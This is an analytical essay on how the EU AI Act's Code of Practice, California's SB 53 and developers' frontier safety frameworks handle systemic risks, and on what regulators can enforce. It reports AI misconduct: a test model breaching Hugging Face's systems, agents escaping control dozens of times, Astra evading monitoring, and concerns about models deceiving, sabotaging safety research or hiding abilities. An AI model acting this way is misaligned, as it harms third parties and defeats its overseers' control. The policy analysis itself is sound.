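Measure 2.1 of the Code requires providers to look for further risks, just as it requires them to assess the four specified ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that providers are "also expected to identify" other risks. That makes the duty sound softer than it is, since the Code uses "will identify" for both.

The search begins with five broad types of risk, listed in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix also gives examples that signatories must draw on:

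- major accidents, and harm to critical sectors or infrastructure
- harm to public mental health, the environment, economic security or non-human welfare
- harm to freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy or democratic processes
- concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including sexual abuse material involving children and intimate images shared without consent.

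A signatory compiles a list of risks its model might pose, analyses them, and decides which are systemic. It might, for instance, list the risk to public mental health from people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. It would consider published research, incidents involving its own and similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel had told it.

Next it would analyse the nature of the risk. Emotional dependence probably grows with the number of users and may be hard to reverse, and the Code treats both as signs of a systemic risk. But the risk must also meet every part of the AI Act's definition. A chatbot with a hundred million users could plausibly have a significant effect on the EU market, and that effect could plausibly spread at scale. Showing that the risk is specific to the most advanced models is harder, because people can also become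 attached to a much simpler chatbot.

The Code requires a company to write scenarios for emotional dependence, test for it and decide how much of it is acceptable, but only if the company has identified it as a systemic risk. Either way, the company must describe its search for risks in the report on the model that it gives the AI Office before release. The AI Office can therefore see how the company decided that no other risk was systemic, but the public may see only a summary.

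### What developers offer in response

In its compliance framework, OpenAI says that it identifies systemic risks through "structured processes" that draw on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies, the US government and the European Commission. The four risks it lists are exactly the four that the Code specifies. Because OpenAI doesn't name any risk that it considered and rejected, readers can't tell whether it searched widely and found no others or copied the Code's list.

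Beyond its Tracked Categories, OpenAI's voluntary framework includes five Research Categories, such as long-range autonomy and nuclear threats. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the findings and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework. But all five are closely related to risks that the Code already specifies. A capability must also have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm to become a Research Category, so OpenAI's high thresholds for severe harm apply here too. A risk to privacy or non-discrimination seems unlikely to qualify.

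When Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation as a risk domain, it said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The EU Code had named the same risk two months earlier, so research may not have been the only reason. The further work Google DeepMind promised was on measuring manipulation, not on looking for new domains.

Meta, which did not sign the Code, also limits its list of emerging risks to potential catastrophes and leaves other harms to separate company processes. OpenAI makes much the same argument in its footnote about lesser harms.

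This is a reasonable description of how companies work, since a company can ban sexual images of children in its usage rules and block them with filters without defining a capability threshold. But it is an incomplete answer to Measure 2.1, because a usage policy doesn't show that the company estimated the risk, or decided how much of it to accept and why. A signatory could fix this fairly easily by recording the risk in its framework and citing the usage policy as the safeguard.

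### The case for a short list

OpenAI described its 2025 revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Focus is the best argument for a short list, because each extra risk takes a lot of work. For every systemic risk a signatory identifies, the Code requires state-of-the-art tests by people who know the subject, and it suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks. A company with a dozen risks would need a dozen sets of expertise and might test every risk badly.

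California's legislature made a similar choice in SB 53, which Goodwin notes concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Other laws may deal with those problems, but few were written with an AI-assisted biological attack in mind.

Supporters of a short list also argue that wider harms are hard to measure in a model because they depend on how people use it. Whether a biased model harms job applicants, for example, depends on whether an employer lets it choose among them. This argument is weaker than the one about focus. A researcher can change the name on a thousand otherwise identical job applications and see whether the model's ratings change, which is much easier than testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Deciding how much bias amounts to a systemic risk is harder, but developers face the same difficulty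 with the thresholds they already have.

### Criticism while the Code was being drafted

The first draft of the Code listed the four systemic risks in the final version plus two others, large-scale discrimination and the automated use of AI in research. In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face objected that the list focused on remote dangers and mostly reflected what large developers had in their own frameworks. It understood why the drafters might do this, since those companies would more readily agree to rules about risks they had chosen themselves. But it thought that smaller developers and people outside the industry would struggle to get their own concerns onto the list.

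Hugging Face was most worried about accidents from hasty commercial use. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one in 2024, which began with a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike. The grid failure above is an accident of this kind, and the final Code covers it only through the duty to look for further risks.

Other parts of the criticism now look weaker. Hugging Face called loss of control "speculative", but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's own systems during a test. The incident makes the danger of autonomous models look much less remote than it did in 2024, although it was not a clear case of a model escaping human control.

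By the third draft, the drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and other signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, told the European Commission that this let companies choose which risks to consider instead of requiring them to investigate. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that a company had chosen to identify.

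The letter's strongest evidence came from an international scientific report on AI safety, which described several harms as already well established, including scams, intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs and violations of privacy. The letter also answered three arguments for the draft:

- **Companies already use such frameworks.** The signatories replied that all but one of the industry frameworks in question failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully, and that many, including Meta's and Google's, omitted bias.
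- **Harms to rights arise in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with them.** The signatories replied that training and fine-tuning also affect these risks, and that the AI Act gives the original developer duties of its own. They cited a list of hazards by MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that developers can identify such risks in a model.
- **Systemic risks must come from the abilities of the most advanced models.** The signatories called this a misreading of the Act, under which a model can also qualify because its impact is equivalent.

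The final Code partly satisfied them. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, welcomed the inclusion of fundamental rights in the main search and the removal of the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks. But it objected to letting companies decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, because it considers all such risk unacceptable. Taken literally, that position would rule out almost any advanced model, since no developer can reduce the probability of serious harm to zero. More practically, ALLAI proposes that a company releasing a model despite a systemic risk should have to show what public benefit justifies it.

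There is still a dispute over whether a risk must be specific to the most advanced AI capabilities to count as systemic, and the answer largely determines how much the search for further risks can find. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter called this condition the core of the Act's definition, in a statement reproduced in Zacherl's edition. They urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks that meet it. The Act's wording supports them, since it defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

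Even on that reading, some wider harms should qualify. An electricity company would let only a very capable model run its grid, and a government would be unlikely to let a weak one decide who receives benefits, so accidents and discrimination in those settings depend on advanced abilities. But a signatory has a reasonable legal argument for leaving out ordinary bias, since older and weaker models are biased too.

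## Separate compliance documents and what can be enforced

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two policies on severe risks, one voluntary and one to comply with the law. California can fine a company for breaking its compliance policy, but probably not for breaking its voluntary one. Whether the state can enforce a promise may therefore depend on which document it appears in.

### Two ways of meeting the law

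Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described it as its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary.

OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework is its statutory framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI must give to the AI Office. Counting the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore has three texts on severe risks, two of them public.

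Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each revised a single public framework instead. It is unclear whether Google also has a separate document for California or the EU. A California document would have to be public, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. As a signatory of the EU Code, Google must also give the AI Office a full framework, which may differ from the one it publishes.

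| Developer | Arrangement | Framework that California could most likely enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two documents since December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| OpenAI | Two public documents since May 2026, and a fuller text for the AI Office | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Google DeepMind | One revised framework; a separate legal document is possible | Frontier Safety Framework, unless Google has published another |
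| Meta | One framework, replaced in April 2026 with wording close to SB 53 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| Microsoft | One framework, revised in February 2026 to reflect the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier Governance Framework, if Microsoft's models are large enough for SB 53 |
| xAI | Uncertain; a fuller framework replaced the August 2025 text | Probably the fuller framework |
| Amazon | Uncertain; the February 2025 framework is older than both the EU Code and SB 53 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, unless Amazon has published another |

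### What California can enforce

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer but requires the developer to follow it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company could be liable, for example, for failing to publish or update its framework, make the required disclosures about a model, or report a critical safety incident. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue on their own behalf. A watchdog group that thinks a company has broken its framework can only publicise the matter and hope the Attorney General acts.

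Developers benefit from careful drafting under this arrangement. OpenAI's firmest promises in its compliance framework concern procedure, such as publishing a change log by a deadline and considering every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. Its promises about risk are looser. For example, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and applies "appropriate" safeguards. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it doesn't define those levels, so the Attorney General might have to show that OpenAI itself had judged the risk too high.

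A company with only one framework exposes all of its promises to enforcement. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* shows why this matters with a case from February 2026. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google then released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

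The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. If that is right, Google kept its promise, which required it to evaluate the model but not to publish the results. If Google's public framework is also its framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could ask to see the evaluations. If Google had made the promise only in a separate voluntary policy, breaking it would probably not have violated SB 53.

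### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February.

The Midas Project, which treated that framework as legally binding, alleged that the rating also required OpenAI, before release, to add safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had done so.

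Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI disputed this reading. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card.

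Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording clear. According to Gallagher, so did Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. The Midas Project added that even OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one lacked this ability.

The second argument is harder to answer, because OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. If a company can't measure the condition that would excuse it from adding a safeguard, the cautious course is to add the safeguard. OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra six months later, when it tightened security because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability.

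The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains a public accusation by a private group. The allegation would also be harder to make today, because OpenAI's statutory compliance framework has no rule that links safeguards against misalignment to a cyber tier. OpenAI could release a similar model in the same way without clearly breaking that framework.

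The voluntary policy might still have some legal force, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI's compliance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the statutory framework, though it is a rather weak basis for that.

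### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made another allegation, this time about the compliance framework. It claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). After publishing the framework in May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a risk tier or had a section for any of the framework's four risks. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

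OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the compliance framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

That reply is mostly right for cyberattack and for chemical and biological weapons, because the two documents share most of their upper thresholds for these risks. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in the third cyber tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so readers can't work out Astra's tier for that risk in the same way. The second loss-of-control tier includes reliably evading monitoring, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring when testers told it to. If OpenAI had published a tier, readers would have known how seriously it took that result.

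It is less clear that the omission was illegal. OpenAI promised to document its assessments in a report on each model and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch. It did not plainly promise to publish a tier, and it may have assigned tiers privately. The Midas Project has a stronger argument that OpenAI published no assessment of loss of control, since OpenAI can hardly have published details of an assessment without mentioning the risk. OpenAI's best reply would be that it published those details under another heading, as tests of monitoring.

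The dispute also shows how using two documents can affect a release. OpenAI told California that it assesses loss of control, but the ratings it published with each model came from a policy that has no such category.

### What the EU can enforce

A company can't limit its European duties by promising little in its framework. The Commission can assess whether a provider complies with Article 55 of the AI Act and whether a signatory to the Code follows it. A framework with vague tiers might be easy to follow in California but still fail the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. European enforcement also doesn't depend on what companies publish.

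The EU's possible fines are also much larger than California's. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly the rate Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, 3% would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so it would have to prove 600 violations to reach that amount. Gallagher doubts that California's maximum deters companies of this size, and she is probably right, although a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy could harm it more than the fine.

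*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers the Commission gained in August. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation. Whistleblowers and companies that build products on another provider's model each have a separate channel.

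The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, calls the AI Office's earlier approach very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

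On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these powers so far.

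The AI Office has access to confidential documents but may still learn about a problem late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

### Legal action after the Hugging Face breach

The largest American case so far also began with that July 2026 breach. On 3 August, the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. They thought OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

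California, which was not among the fifteen, opened its own formal investigation in August. The California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

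The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims.

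The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That fits the account in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), which reported that SB 53 did not cover the breach and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considered the gap a mistake. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company once opposed. The suit could still involve SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices and the state can use a breach of another statute as evidence of one.

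The state argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, then failing to comply with its own internal policies. If a court accepts this argument, a company could be liable for breaking any safety promise, including one in a policy it calls voluntary. However, the state would have to prove more than under SB 53, because it must show both that the company's statements were misleading and that the company did not follow them. A ruling against OpenAI might also lead other developers to promise less in public.

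### The arguments for and against two documents

Anthropic's main argument is that a voluntary policy can go further than the law. Its own policy partly supports this, since it includes a voluntary threshold for automated research and development, which none of the legal lists names as a separate risk. OpenAI similarly applies its Preparedness Framework regardless of the amounts of computing power that determine which models the laws cover. If every voluntary promise became legally binding, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to make fewer of them.

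The argument that voluntary policies can be revised faster is weaker, because SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from revising a statutory policy as soon as it learns something new, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons. OpenAI adds some steps of its own. Its legal staff oversee changes to the compliance framework, and material updates go to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU Code.

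Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, offers a better argument for flexibility. According to Gallagher, he said its strict rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Reaching a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors did not. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But heavy fines would add to the pressure, and a company that skews its test results to avoid a threshold is more dangerous than one that admits reaching it and applies imperfect safeguards.

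Gallagher nevertheless thinks the two-document arrangement lets companies minimise their legal duties. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to follow.

She also points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety requirements. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety practices as competition grew. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so the law did not apply to it. This example is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Anthropic made the change openly, and SB 53 would have allowed it to remove the commitment from a statutory framework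 too, as long as it gave reasons.

The mismatch between risk domains is the more serious objection. Anthropic and OpenAI both list harmful manipulation in their compliance frameworks but set no threshold for it in their voluntary policies. A regulator who reads the compliance framework will see that the company assesses manipulation, but the people who decide on a release may be working mainly from the voluntary policy. A company could fix this without merging the documents by stating in its voluntary policy that it will not release a model until staff have completed the assessments in the compliance framework, and then publishing those assessments with the model.

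Thin statutory documents also make it harder for the law to achieve its wider purpose. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, explain that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government check what they claim. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) This approach is supposed to produce evidence for later policy, but it can't do that well if all the detail is in documents the state has no power to check. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks should contain.

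Gallagher goes further and argues that companies should not write the standards at all. She compares AI with accounting in the United States, where a private expert body writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision and public companies do not write the rules for their own audits. She also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who thinks it is a strength that the law is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, so she wants technical experts rather than legislators to draft the standards.

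### Anthropic's proposal for federal law

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. It is good evidence of which risks the company thinks a law should name. Anthropic chose biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Its criteria were that the harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly enabled by advanced AI in the near term.

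Manipulation is not on the list, although Anthropic's compliance framework covers it, and Anthropic does not explain the omission. Its criteria resemble those of OpenAI and Meta, whose policies also leave manipulation out. Anthropic probably covers manipulation only because of the EU Code. If so, it apparently would not ask Congress to add the same duty.

The proposal is also narrower on weapons. In December 2025, Anthropic recommended that federal law cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Six months later it named only biological weapons, although its voluntary policy still has a threshold for chemical ones. The new proposal does include cyberattack and automated research, which Anthropic did not mention in its summary of the earlier one. Anthropic expects the list to change as understanding improves.

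On enforcement, Anthropic proposes considerably more than SB 53 requires:

- The law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.
- Developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. They would also publish a report on all four risks at least every six months.
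- An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own view of the developer's risk report.
- Penalties for failing to test models, publish a framework or report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic also thinks that government should eventually have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. It offers several options without choosing one, including one that would let an agency act only by going to court. It opposes any federal override of state laws unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's proposal.

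These measures would partly address the weakness of thin compliance documents. A company could still write a vague framework, but its risk reports would have to contain enough evidence for readers to follow most of its reasoning, and an outside evaluator would publicly state any disagreements. That would be a real improvement for the four risks on the list, but manipulation is not among them, so a company could leave it out of every report and still comply.
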